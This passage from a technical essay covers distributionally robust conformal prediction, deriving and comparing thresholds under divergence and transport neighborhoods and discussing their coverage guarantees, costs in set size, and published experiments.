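Coverage falls gradually as ρ* rises above ρ, which is why Cauchois and colleagues call the degradation graceful. For chi-square, the drop below τ grows with the square root of the true shift. But a user who assumes ρ = 0.1 when ρ* = 1 loses 13 percentage points of coverage, and I would not call a drop to 77% graceful in a medical application.

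These figures are lower bounds, and most shifts of the same size do less harm.

The effect of a misjudged radius on coverage depends on the divergence. With KL, assuming a radius of 0.01 when the true radius is 0.05 leaves a guarantee of 84.7%, compared with 79.3% without protection. For total variation, the closed form that Rahaman and colleagues give implies that, for radii up to α, coverage falls short of the target by at most ρ* − ρ, the true radius minus the assumed one. The same mistake therefore lowers the guarantee by four points, to 86%.

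### Coverage for the calibration set at hand

The coverage in the theorem is an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one, and its threshold may be too low by chance. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens without any shift. They drew 1,000 calibration images at random from the ImageNet validation set, computed the plain threshold for a 90% target, and measured coverage on the other 49,000 images. Over 1,000 such draws, coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the draws reached 90%.

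The robust threshold's coverage also depends on which calibration set is drawn. When the threshold is the 963rd smallest of 1,000 calibration scores, about 58% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage against the worst distribution in the neighborhood. In the 5% of sets with the lowest coverage, worst-case coverage is below about 88.4%.

A stronger guarantee, called calibration-conditional or training-conditional, requires the target coverage for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. Vovk studied it for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof that carries over to the robust threshold.

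The $k$-th smallest score has coverage below τ under $P$ only if at least $k$ calibration scores fall below the τ-quantile of $P$. Each score does so with probability at most τ, so about $n\tau$ of them are expected there at most. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the count exceeds $n\tau$ by $n\gamma$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. Setting this equal to δ gives the extra inflation

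$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A threshold at level $\tau + \gamma$ therefore has coverage of at least $\tau$ under $P$ for a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. For each of those sets, the worst-case bound gives $1-\alpha$ coverage under every distribution in the neighborhood.

With $n = 1000$ and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.0387. Added to 0.9611, it brings the level to 0.9998, and the threshold becomes the largest calibration score. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it ignores how little a count varies when nearly every score falls on the same side. Duchi's sharper bound, which uses the variance, needs only the 978th score. Exact binomial probabilities, which Long and colleagues also consider, bring it down to the 972nd, nine places above the threshold for average coverage. (Calibration-conditional guarantees also need larger samples before the threshold is finite.)

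On ImageNet, with δ = 0.1, the exact rule reached 90% coverage in 90.4% of draws and raised the average set size from 1.8 labels to 2.0. The Hoeffding rule reached 90% coverage in every draw, with an average set size of 2.7 labels.

Long and colleagues found the same gap under shift. They calibrated on clean images and tested on images with mild motion blur, using a threshold that allows for shifts within a Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood, in which scores may also move by small amounts. They had tuned the neighborhood so that average coverage would reach the target at this level of blur. Average coverage was 90.7%, but only 74.5% of the calibration draws reached 90%. With the Hoeffding inflation, all of them did, and the median set size grew from 2.5 labels to 6.8.

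### Choices made after seeing the data

The guarantee holds even if an opponent sees the calibration scores before choosing the test distribution, provided that distribution is within ρ of $P$ and the test point is drawn fresh from it. The first step of the proof applies to every calibration set and to all distributions in the neighborhood at once, so seeing the scores doesn't help the opponent break the guarantee.

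It does help an opponent who can leave the neighborhood. Such an opponent can reduce coverage to zero by replaying the recorded calibration cases whose scores exceed the threshold. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the distribution of replayed cases has infinite chi-square and KL divergence from $P$, even though every case came from $P$.

The user has less freedom than the opponent because the ranking argument requires a rank $k$ that does not depend on the scores. Someone who tries several radii and keeps the one with the most convenient sets therefore loses the guarantee. Estimating ρ from the calibration data requires a separate argument. Tuning the model on the calibration data causes a similar problem, which Zhao and colleagues avoid by optimizing their decisions on one sample and calibrating on another.

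### Single inputs and subgroups

Coverage of 90% under every distribution in the neighborhood is still an average over inputs, not a guarantee for each one. Duchi restates a result of Vovk's about the stronger guarantee. If the inputs are continuous and the answers are real numbers, any method that guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, must return sets of infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

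A bound on the average limits how many inputs can have a high miss rate. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality to the miss rate. If it averages at most 10% over the inputs, it can exceed 50% for at most a fifth of them. The robust method keeps the same bound on the average for every $Q$ in the neighborhood, so this limit also holds for inputs drawn from any such $Q$.

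The limit is tighter when coverage varies little between inputs. At a 95% target, Markov's inequality guarantees at least 50% coverage for nine inputs in ten. If the variance of coverage across inputs is 0.01, Colombo's second bound raises that minimum to 65%. Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015 on four datasets, but the data were unshifted, and a shift may change the variance.

The radius determines how small a subgroup can be and still have guaranteed coverage. Testing only on a group that makes up a share $p$ of the calibration population is a shift with chi-square divergence $1/p - 1$. A radius of 0.1 therefore guarantees coverage only within groups that make up at least 91% of the population, and a radius of 1 only within groups that make up at least half. Covering a group with a 20% share would require a radius of 4.

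Users who can name the groups in advance have a less demanding option. They can compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration scores alone, as Zhao and colleagues do for constraints that must hold in each of several classes. The robust rank also works within each group, but at a chi-square radius of 0.1 each group then needs at least 25 calibration scores for its threshold to be finite.

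## Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods

A camera lens that goes slightly out of focus blurs every image a little. If blurred images never occurred during calibration, this seemingly small shift has infinite KL and chi-square divergences, because reweighting sharp images cannot produce blurred ones.

The divergence between the score distributions may still be finite, because sharp and blurred images can have overlapping scores, but the user cannot determine its size from the strength of the blur. Transport distances avoid this problem by measuring how far probability mass must move to turn $P$ into $Q$, so a slight blur is a small shift. Aolaritei et al. (NeurIPS 2025) use a neighborhood that allows small movements of all the mass and arbitrary movements of a small part of it.

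### Measuring how far mass moves

A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of two points $Z$ and $Z'$, where $Z$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ on its own has distribution $Q$. It amounts to a transport plan, because it specifies how much of the mass at each point $z$ goes to each point $z'$. Many plans turn $P$ into $Q$, and each of the following distances uses the best plan by its own criterion:

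- $W_\infty(P,Q)$, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest achievable value of the longest distance that any mass travels.
- $W_1(P,Q)$, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest achievable average distance, $\inf \mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|$.
- $\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P,Q)$, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance at tolerance ε, is the smallest achievable fraction of mass that travels farther than ε, $\inf \Pr(\|Z-Z'\|>\varepsilon)$.

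Because scores are single numbers, an optimal transport plan sends each quantile of $P$ to the same quantile of $Q$. $W_\infty$ is then the largest gap between matching quantiles, and $W_1$ is the average gap, which equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

Suppose the scores are errors of a temperature forecast. If every error grows by 0.5 degrees, both $W_\infty$ and $W_1$ are 0.5, and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance at tolerance 0.5 is zero. If instead the largest 1% of errors grow by 50 degrees and the rest stay the same, $W_1$ is again 0.5, but $W_\infty$ is 50 and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance at the same tolerance is 0.01. A $W_\infty$ ball describes the second shift poorly, because any ball large enough to contain it also contains the shift in which every error grows by 50 degrees.

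The Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood with parameters ε and ρ contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P,Q) \le \rho$. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that these are exactly the distributions obtained from $P$ by first moving each unit of mass by at most ε and then moving a fraction of at most ρ anywhere. The movements may depend on the data, so an opponent can choose which cases to corrupt, for instance those that the prediction set barely covers.

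### The threshold for a Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood

Consider first a neighborhood of the score distribution itself. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the scores under $P$, and let $q$ be a threshold. Couple an original score $S$ with a shifted score $S'$ so that they differ by more than ε with probability at most ρ. Whenever $S \le q-\varepsilon$ and the score moves by at most ε, the shifted score is still at or below $q$. Coverage under $Q$ is therefore at least

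$$F(q-\varepsilon) - \rho.$$

An opponent can get arbitrarily close to this bound by raising every score by ε and then moving probability mass ρ from the scores that are still covered to just above $q$. The bound is therefore the exact worst-case coverage, as long as it isn't negative.

For coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, the threshold must satisfy $F(q-\varepsilon) \ge 1-\alpha+\rho$. The smallest such threshold is the worst-case quantile:

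$$\sup_{\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P,Q)\le\rho} \text{Quantile}(1-\alpha;\,Q) \;=\; \text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho;\,P) + \varepsilon.$$

The global part of the shift raises the quantile level, as in the f-divergence method, and the local part adds ε to the threshold. When ε = 0, the neighborhood is the total variation ball, and the level $1-\alpha+\rho$ matches the one derived earlier for that distance. When ρ = 0, the neighborhood is the $W_\infty$ ball, and the threshold is the ordinary quantile plus ε.

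As with total variation, the formula requires ρ ≤ α. For larger ρ, Aolaritei and colleagues state that the worst-case quantile is the largest score under $P$. But the sequence of distributions they construct in the same remark has quantiles that grow without limit, so the safe choice is an infinite threshold.

With $n$ calibration scores, the user takes the score of rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\rho)\rceil$ and adds $\varepsilon$ to get the threshold. By the ranking argument, the selected score has average coverage of at least $1-\alpha+\rho$ under $P$. For every calibration set, the threshold's coverage under any distribution in the neighborhood is at least the selected score's coverage under $P$ minus $\rho$. Averaging over calibration sets therefore gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, without Jensen's inequality.

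For $n = 1000$, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the rank is 921. Aolaritei and colleagues' published correction gives the 922nd score, one rank higher than necessary, because their proof adds a full unit for rounding. In the temperature example, suppose a new station's errors are up to 0.3 degrees larger than before and 2% of its readings are worthless. If the 921st residual is 2.6 degrees, the robust interval is plus or minus 2.9 degrees.

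Underestimating ρ lowers coverage by as much as it does for total variation. If ε is underestimated and the true local movement is ε* > ε, the guarantee falls by the share of calibration scores within ε* − ε below the selected score. This share may be almost zero if scores are sparse in that range, but it can be large if they are dense.

Transport neighborhoods are less suited to changes in the makeup of a population, such as the earlier example of a patient group that grows from 40% to 60% of cases. If every score in that group is at least 4 units above every other patient's score, a fifth of the mass must move at least 4 units, so $W_\infty$ is at least 4. With a tolerance below 4, the Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood needs ρ = 0.2, which is too large for α = 0.1, but a modest chi-square radius covers the same shift.

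### From data to scores

Users usually know more about movements in the data than about movements in the scores. An engineer may know how much noise a sensor adds to each pixel, for example, but not how the noise changes the score of the correct label. A Lipschitz constant converts one into the other. A score is $k$-Lipschitz if moving a data point by any distance changes the score by at most $k$ times that distance:

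$$|s(z)-s(z')| \le k\,\|z-z'\|.$$

Mass that moves at most ε in the data then moves at most $k\varepsilon$ in the scores. If the data distribution lies in a neighborhood with parameters ε and ρ, the score distribution therefore lies in one with parameters $k\varepsilon$ and ρ, and the threshold becomes $\text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho;\,P)+k\varepsilon$. The fraction ρ does not change because it covers points that can move anywhere in the data, which can already take any available score.

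The same argument works for average distances. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound the effect of a covariate shift on the scores by a constant times the $W_1$ distance between the input distributions. Users can estimate this distance without labels. If the score divides prediction errors by scale factors, the constant depends on the smallest factor, $\sigma_{\min}$. In the planning method of Rahaman and colleagues, a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon_W$ in the data distribution becomes an error of at most $\varepsilon_W/\sigma_{\min}$ in the score distribution, so one very small scale factor can make the correction large.

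Unlike the corresponding step for f-divergences, the Lipschitz step can make the worst case more pessimistic, because the score neighborhood may contain distributions that no permitted movement of the data can produce. The constant $k$ is the score's steepest slope anywhere in the data space, even where data rarely occur. For example, the score $x^2$ on inputs between 0 and 10 has a global constant of 20, so a movement of 0.1 adds 2 to the threshold. If all calibration inputs lie below 1, the same movement can raise their scores by at most 0.21.

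The Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood allows a smaller constant. Suppose that, for all but a fraction η of the calibration population, movements of at most ε change the score by at most $k_0\varepsilon$. A score then changes by more than $k_0\varepsilon$ only if its data point moved farther than ε or belongs to the exceptional fraction. The score distribution therefore stays within the Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood with parameters $k_0\varepsilon$ and ρ + η. Establishing η for a neural network is hard because the user has to bound the score on the whole ball around each point.

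The argument needs the score to have a bounded slope, and some scores have no finite Lipschitz constant. Aolaritei and colleagues write that continuity on a closed and bounded region is sufficient, but the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope is unbounded near zero.

The constant also depends on the norm used to measure distance. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 channel values. If noise changes each value by at most $u$, the image moves at most $u$ in the maximum norm but can move as much as $388u$ in the Euclidean norm, so a constant derived for one of these norms is invalid for the other.

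Conformal methods for adversarially perturbed inputs solve a closely related problem. If an attacker can move each test input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$ without changing its label, the resulting distribution is within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of $P$, because pairing each clean input with its altered version gives a coupling that moves no mass farther than $r$. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) describes a method, proposed by Gendler and colleagues in 2021, that builds a known Lipschitz constant into the score. The method averages a score between 0 and 1 over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies the inverse of the normal distribution function. An attack of size $r$ changes the result by at most $r/\sigma$, so shifting the threshold by $r/\sigma$ restores coverage,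 just as $k\varepsilon$ does above. Zargarbashi and colleagues get tighter bounds and smaller sets by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. They also protect against an attacker who alters a limited number of calibration points, which a neighborhood for the test distribution does not cover.

### When only the average movement has a limit

A $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ limits the average distance that mass moves, so an adversary can leave most scores unchanged and use all the allowed movement on a few. The adversary does best by moving scores just below the threshold, since they need the smallest shift to become coverage failures.

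Let $t$ be a threshold above the ordinary $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, and suppose the scores have a continuous distribution. Under $P$, a fraction $1-F(t)$ of scores exceeds $t$. To raise this fraction to α, the opponent has to lift the scores between the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile and $t$. The score at level $u$ is $F^{-1}(u)$, so it has to travel $t-F^{-1}(u)$. If the total cost is at least $r$, no distribution in the ball can have a miss rate above α. The smallest safe threshold therefore solves

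$$\int_{1-\alpha}^{F(t)} \big(t - F^{-1}(u)\big)\,du = r.$$

If $t$ lies at or beyond the largest score under $P$, then $F(t) = 1$ and the integral equals α times the difference between $t$ and the average of the worst α tail. The threshold is then

$$t = \text{mean of the worst } \alpha \text{ tail} + \frac{r}{\alpha}.$$

This tail mean is the conditional value-at-risk, a standard risk measure in finance. The expression is also an upper bound when $t$ lies below the largest score. Each unit of radius can add as much as 10 units to the tail mean at α = 0.1, and as much as 100 at α = 0.01.

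Operations researchers derived matching results for chance constraints, which require a decision to satisfy a condition with a given probability. In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) center a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ at the empirical distribution of $N$ data points. The worst case in this ball comes from moving points into the unsafe region, nearest first, until the distance moved, averaged over all $N$ points, reaches $r$. Only part of the last point's probability mass may move. A decision is safe if and only if moving the nearest fraction α of the data into the unsafe region requires an average distance of at least $r$. For 1,000 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the distances from the 100 largest scores up to the threshold $t$ must add up to at least $1000r$, counting zero for scores already above $t$.

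Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, obtained an equivalent result through duality. Introduce a price λ per unit of distance. At this price, an opponent who gains 1 for each miss will lift a score only if the trip costs less than 1. Applied to a threshold $t$, Xie's argument gives the largest possible miss rate as

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max\{0,\; 1-\lambda\max(t-S,0)\}\big]\Big\}.$$

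For this to be at most α, the threshold $t$ must be at least $r/\alpha$ plus the mean of the worst α tail, with scores above $t$ counted as $t$. This condition agrees with the integral equation and explains why the uncapped tail mean gives a safe upper bound.

Suppose the 100 largest of 1,000 temperature residuals average 3.4 degrees. With a $W_1$ radius of 0.05 degrees, a threshold of 3.9 degrees is high enough for every distribution in the ball around the empirical one. For a $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, the threshold need only be 0.05 degrees above the ordinary quantile. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xie separates the test shift from the sampling error of the data, so their radius has to allow for both. The ranking argument doesn't immediately provide a correction, because the $W_1$ threshold depends on the spacing of the largest scores as well as their ranks.

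For example, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the integral is $(t-0.9)^2/2$ for $t$ up to 1. The threshold is therefore $0.9+\sqrt{2r}$ for radii up to 0.005. For larger radii, the tail-mean formula gives $0.95+10r$. The table compares these thresholds with those for $W_\infty$ and also lists the lowest coverage possible with the unadjusted threshold of 0.9.

| Radius $r$ | $W_\infty$ threshold | $W_1$ threshold | Lowest coverage without protection, $W_\infty$ | Lowest coverage without protection, $W_1$ |
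|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9001 | 0.914 | 89.99% | 88.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.945 | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 89.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.910 | 1.050 | 89.0% | 75.9% |

If the score can never exceed 1, the $W_1$ threshold admits every answer at a radius of 0.005, which makes the guarantee useless. This radius allows an average movement of only half a percent of the score range, but the opponent can concentrate that movement on the tenth of the scores just below the threshold.

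A simpler bound replaces the exact calculation with a single property of the scores. If their density under $P$ never exceeds $L$, the coverage of any threshold changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2L\,W_1}.$$

Xu and colleagues take this inequality from probability theory. When the density is at most $L$, probability mass $\delta$ just below the threshold occupies an interval at least $\delta/L$ long. Moving all of it over the threshold requires a Wasserstein distance of at least $\delta^2/(2L)$, so a shift of size $W_1$ can reduce coverage by at most $\sqrt{2L\,W_1}$.

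For uniform scores, $L$ is 1 and the bound equals the loss in the table. For other distributions the bound can be far too large, because $L$ is the highest density anywhere, while the loss depends only on the density near the threshold. Exponential scores with mean 1, for example, have their highest density, 1, at zero, but a density of only 0.1 at the 0.9 quantile. With a radius of 0.001, the bound on the loss is 4.5 percentage points, while the exact worst case is about 1.4 points. The bound would be even looser for a confident classifier, whose scores mostly lie close to zero.

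Xu and colleagues prefer $W_1$ to total variation because total variation does not depend on where along the score axis two distributions differ. They also train representations that reduce the $W_1$ distance. $W_1$ makes sense as a training objective, but the $W_1$ ball has a drawback for choosing a threshold, because even a tiny average movement in the scores may be concentrated where it reduces coverage most.

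### Experiments with noisy images and camera traps

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set α = 0.1 and used the negative logarithm of the estimated label probability as the score. They calibrated on clean images, then created a shift with a local and a global part. For the local part, they added independent noise between $-u$ and $u$ to every channel of every pixel, after normalizing the images with their dataset's mean and standard deviation. For the global part, they replaced a fraction $p$ of the test labels with a neighboring label.

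The shifts had $(p,u)$ equal to (0.01, 0.25), (0.025, 0.5) and (0.05, 1.0), and each experiment used 30 random splits into calibration and test data. The researchers set ρ = $p$ for the label corruption and ε = $ku$ for the noise. Estimating a global Lipschitz constant gave a loose bound, so they fixed $k = 2$ after finding that it was enough for coverage in all their tests. At the strongest shift, ε is 2 on the logarithmic scale, so the method admits labels with probabilities down to about one seventh of the previous limit, in addition to the effect of the higher quantile level.

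Plain conformal prediction lost more coverage as $p$ and $u$ grew. The Lévy–Prokhorov method and the chi-square method of Cauchois and colleagues both kept their coverage at all three strengths. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were considerably smaller on MNIST.

The coverage in these experiments is more an empirical success than a test of the theorem, because no one showed that $k = 2$ bounds the slope of the score. One reason such a small value can work is that independent noise in thousands of channels partly cancels out, while a Lipschitz constant has to allow for the single most harmful direction. An attacker who chose the noise could move the scores much farther with the same $u$.

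Part of the difference between the Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-square methods on MNIST may come from imperfect tuning of the chi-square radius. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned this radius separately for every combination of $p$ and $u$, because they considered the published procedures for estimating it too complex and restrictive. They report that coverage was so sensitive to the radius that the smallest adequate value was hard to find. But one value of $k$ worked for all the simulated shifts, whereas the chi-square method needed a new radius for each. The experiment favored the Lévy–Prokhorov method in this respect, since the researchers knew $p$ and $u$ and had built the shift from exactly the two kinds of movement that the neighborhood describes.

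They also tested a natural shift using iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras with 182 classes. They calibrated on images from the same camera positions as the training data and tested on images from a shifted distribution, in which lighting, background, vegetation and animal frequencies can differ. They measured coverage over a grid with ε between 0 and 2 and ρ between 0 and 0.02, rather than fixing the parameters in advance. Several combinations reached 90% coverage, since a larger ε can compensate for a smaller ρ. The smallest prediction sets with this coverage contained about 7 classes. Choosing such a combination required the labels of the test images, which a user would not have, and the researchers leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

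Long and colleagues applied both kinds of transport neighborhood to the nuScenes driving dataset. A simple model predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, and the score was the error in meters. They calibrated on vehicles that drove straight and tested on vehicles that turned. The 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 meters for vehicles that drove straight and 29.7 meters for those that turned, and plain conformal prediction's coverage fell to 66.9%. A Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with ε = 5 meters and ρ = 0.05 brought average coverage back to 90.5%, with a prediction region 30.2 meters in radius.

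The $W_\infty$ threshold, with a neighborhood radius of 8 meters, achieved 91.8% coverage. $W_\infty$ is the largest gap between matching quantiles, and the gap at the 90th percentile is 9.5 meters, so the turning vehicles lay outside the assumed neighborhood. Coverage still exceeded 90% because the threshold included an allowance of almost 3 meters for unlucky calibration sets. Without it, the prediction region's radius would have been about 28.3 meters, less than the 29.7 meters needed for 90% coverage.

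## What robustness costs in set size and when the sets become trivial

A robust threshold enlarges the prediction set for every input, whether or not a shift occurs. The size of the increase depends on the upper tail of the scores.

### How the tail of the scores sets the price

When the score is the absolute residual, the interval's width is proportional to the threshold. At α = 0.1, a chi-square radius of 0.1 raises the level from 0.9 to 0.961. For Gaussian residuals, this moves the threshold from 1.64 to 2.07 standard deviations, so the intervals become 26% wider. If large errors are much more common, with $P(S > t) = t^{-2}$ for $t \ge 1$, the same change of level makes the intervals 60% wider. The table gives the robust width as a multiple of the ordinary width.

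| Radius ρ | Chi-square, Gaussian | Chi-square, tail $t^{-2}$ | KL, Gaussian | KL, tail $t^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.44 | 2.91 | 238 |

Let $m$ be the miss rate under $P$ at the raised threshold. With the tail $t^{-2}$, that threshold is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the intervals widen by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha/m}$. A KL radius of 1 requires a miss rate about 57,000 times smaller than $\alpha$, which gives the factor of 238. A Gaussian tail falls so quickly that the same miss rate widens the intervals by a factor of less than three. If the absolute errors are uniform between zero and some maximum, the intervals never need to widen by more than 11% at any f-divergence radius, because an 11% widening already brings the threshold to the largest possible error.

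Intervals can stop being useful long before they become infinite. For example, if a model with Gaussian errors explains 61% of the variance of a Gaussian outcome, its robust intervals at a chi-square radius of 1 are as wide as an ordinary 90% interval that ignores the inputs.

For a classifier, robustness adds to the prediction set every label whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one. With the score $-\log p(y \mid x)$ and a threshold $q$, the set contains only labels with a probability of at least $e^{-q}$, so it has at most $e^q$ labels. Raising $q$ from 3 to 4 therefore raises the maximum set size from 20 labels to 54, though a confident prediction may gain none.

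Cauchois and colleagues found that chi-square sets, with radii estimated from the calibration data, had higher coverage than plain conformal sets on new images and were not substantially larger. They calibrated on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and tested on newer images that other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedures. Plain conformal prediction covered about 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and about 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%.

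### When the threshold becomes infinite

The corrected method returns the trivial set when the rank $\lceil (n+1)\,g^{-1}(1-\alpha) \rceil$ exceeds $n$, which happens exactly when

$$g^{-1}(1-\alpha) > \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

To find the largest radius with a finite threshold, set the level to $\beta = n/(n+1)$ and compute the Bernoulli divergence between coverage $1-\alpha$ and coverage $\beta$. For chi-square, the numerator is $(\beta - (1-\alpha))^2 = (\alpha(n+1)-1)^2/(n+1)^2$ and the denominator is $\beta(1-\beta) = n/(n+1)^2$. The sets are therefore trivial for

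$$\rho > \frac{(\alpha(n+1)-1)^2}{n}.$$

For KL, the limit is $(1-\alpha)\log\frac{(1-\alpha)(n+1)}{n} + \alpha\log(\alpha(n+1))$, and for total variation it is $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$. At α = 0.1, these are the largest usable radii:

| Calibration scores $n$ | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 0.37 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 99.8 | 0.60 | 0.0999 |

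The largest chi-square radius that avoids trivial sets grows roughly in proportion to $n$. The KL limit grows with $\log n$, so ten times as many calibration points raise it by only 0.23. For total variation, more data hardly raise the limit, and a radius of α or more gives trivial sets for any $n$.

A higher coverage target lowers all these limits. With 1,000 calibration points, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chi-square limit from 9.8 to 0.081 and the KL limit from 0.37 to 0.014. A user who wants 99% coverage under a chi-square shift of 0.1 therefore needs more calibration points or has to accept trivial sets.

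Just below the limit, the threshold is the largest calibration score, which varies a lot between samples. With 100 Gaussian residuals, the largest absolute residual falls between 2.3 and 3.3 standard deviations in 80% of samples. With the tail $t^{-2}$, that range is 6.6 to 31, compared with an ordinary threshold of about 3.2. Two users with the same model and radius but different calibration samples could then get intervals whose widths differ by a factor of four.

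The uncorrected version of the method never returns an infinite threshold, because its rank $\lceil n\,g^{-1}(1-\alpha) \rceil$ cannot exceed $n$. For large radii it keeps using the largest calibration score, and the finite-sample theorem then guarantees a coverage of only $g_\rho(n/(n+1))$. For chi-square this is

$$\frac{n-\sqrt{\rho n}}{n+1}.$$

With 100 calibration points and a radius of 1, the user gets a finite set by accepting a guarantee of 89.1% instead of the requested 90%. With a radius of 10, the guarantee drops to 67.7%. With 1,000 points and a KL radius of 1, it is 77.9%. I think a finite set is often more useful here than a trivial one, but the user should report the lower guarantee.

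For a $W_1$ neighborhood, by contrast, the threshold stays finite for every radius $r$ and any number of calibration points, but it grows quickly with $r$. It is at most $r/\alpha$ plus the mean of the largest α fraction of scores. At α = 0.1, a radius of 1 raises the threshold from 1.6 to 12.1 for standard Gaussian residuals and from 3.2 to 15.7 for residuals with tail $t^{-2}$. A thin tail does little to limit this growth, because the worst-case distribution can put probability on scores that rarely or never occurred in calibration.

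### Harmless shifts that use up the radius

Divergences between data distributions grow with the number of inputs, even if those inputs have no effect on the scores. Suppose a model has $d$ independent Gaussian inputs and each mean shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. KL divergences add across independent inputs, so the total is $0.005d$. For the chi-square divergence, the quantities $1+\chi^2$ multiply, so the total is $e^{0.01d}-1$. With one input, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the chi-square divergence is 0.01. With 50 inputs they are 0.25 and 0.65, and with 1,000 inputs they are 5 and about 22,000.

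A user who sets the radius to the divergence of the inputs soon reaches the limits in the table above. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the sets are trivial for more than six inputs under total variation, 73 under KL, and 238 under chi-square. Yet if the model's errors do not depend on the inputs, plain conformal prediction would still have 90% coverage after this shift.

Covariate shift also leaves less of the radius for conditional shift. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the joint distributions is the sum of the divergence between the input distributions and the average divergence between the distributions of $Y$ given $X$. Ai and Ren simulated a conditional shift of only 0.01 together with input shifts of up to 0.64, and a robust method whose radius covered the sum often returned infinite intervals. With their 1,000 calibration points, an input shift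 of 0.64 alone exceeds the limit of 0.37.

A common objection is that a ball around $P$ contains distributions no real deployment would produce. The worst of these makes every kind of coverage failure more common by the same factor, regardless of what the user knows about the application. Ai and Ren call the joint approach overly conservative because it guards against the worst covariate shift even when unlabelled test inputs show the actual one. Xu and colleagues also criticize worst-case methods for producing excessively large sets.

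It helps that the radius has to cover only the shift in the score distribution, which can be far smaller than the shift in the data. Suppose the 50 inputs above shift as described without affecting the residuals, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian residuals separately grows by 10%. Widening the intervals by 10% would restore 90% coverage exactly. A radius equal to the chi-square divergence between the score distributions, 0.023, widens the original intervals by 13%, while a radius equal to the divergence between the joint distributions, 0.69, widens them by 54%.

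In this example, nearly all of the excess comes from measuring the shift in the data instead of the scores. The worst case over score distributions adds only three percentage points. It adds more for larger shifts. If the residuals grow by 30%, the right chi-square radius for the scores widens the intervals by 44%. If they grow by 41% or more, the chi-square divergence is infinite, even though a finite widening would still be enough.

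The reply supports using the ball but makes its radius harder to choose, because measuring the divergence between the score distributions takes labelled test data, which users rarely have before deployment.

### Better scores

A good score can remove much of the tail that widens robust prediction intervals. Suppose the residuals are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for 80% of the inputs and 5 for the other 20%. With the absolute residual as the score, a chi-square radius of 0.1 raises the threshold from 3.4 to 6.5, making every interval 91% wider. Dividing each residual by its local standard deviation makes the scores Gaussian, and the intervals become only 26% wider. Their average half-width rises from 3.0 to 3.7, which is only slightly more than the 3.4 of the non-robust intervals based on the absolute residual.

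A more accurate model can also reduce the effect of a shift on the scores. Cauchois and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten Gaussian inputs. They gradually replaced the correct linear predictor with a wrong one, then moved the mean of one input by two standard deviations. With the correct predictor, the residuals were pure noise, so the input shift could not affect them. Plain conformal prediction kept its 95% coverage, and the robust sets were only slightly larger.

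As the predictor got worse, its residuals began to depend on the inputs. Coverage of the plain conformal sets then fell sharply, while the robust sets kept their coverage over a fairly wide range of errors. The robust sets also grew, partly because a completely wrong predictor in this setup makes the residuals 73% larger even without a shift. That increase is larger than the 60% widening caused by a chi-square radius of 1 with Gaussian residuals.

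### Training that brings the score distributions closer

Xu and colleagues build this idea into the training of a regression model. Their method, Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction (WR-CP), starts from the bound $\sqrt{2L\,W_1}$ on the change in coverage and splits the shift in the scores into two parts:

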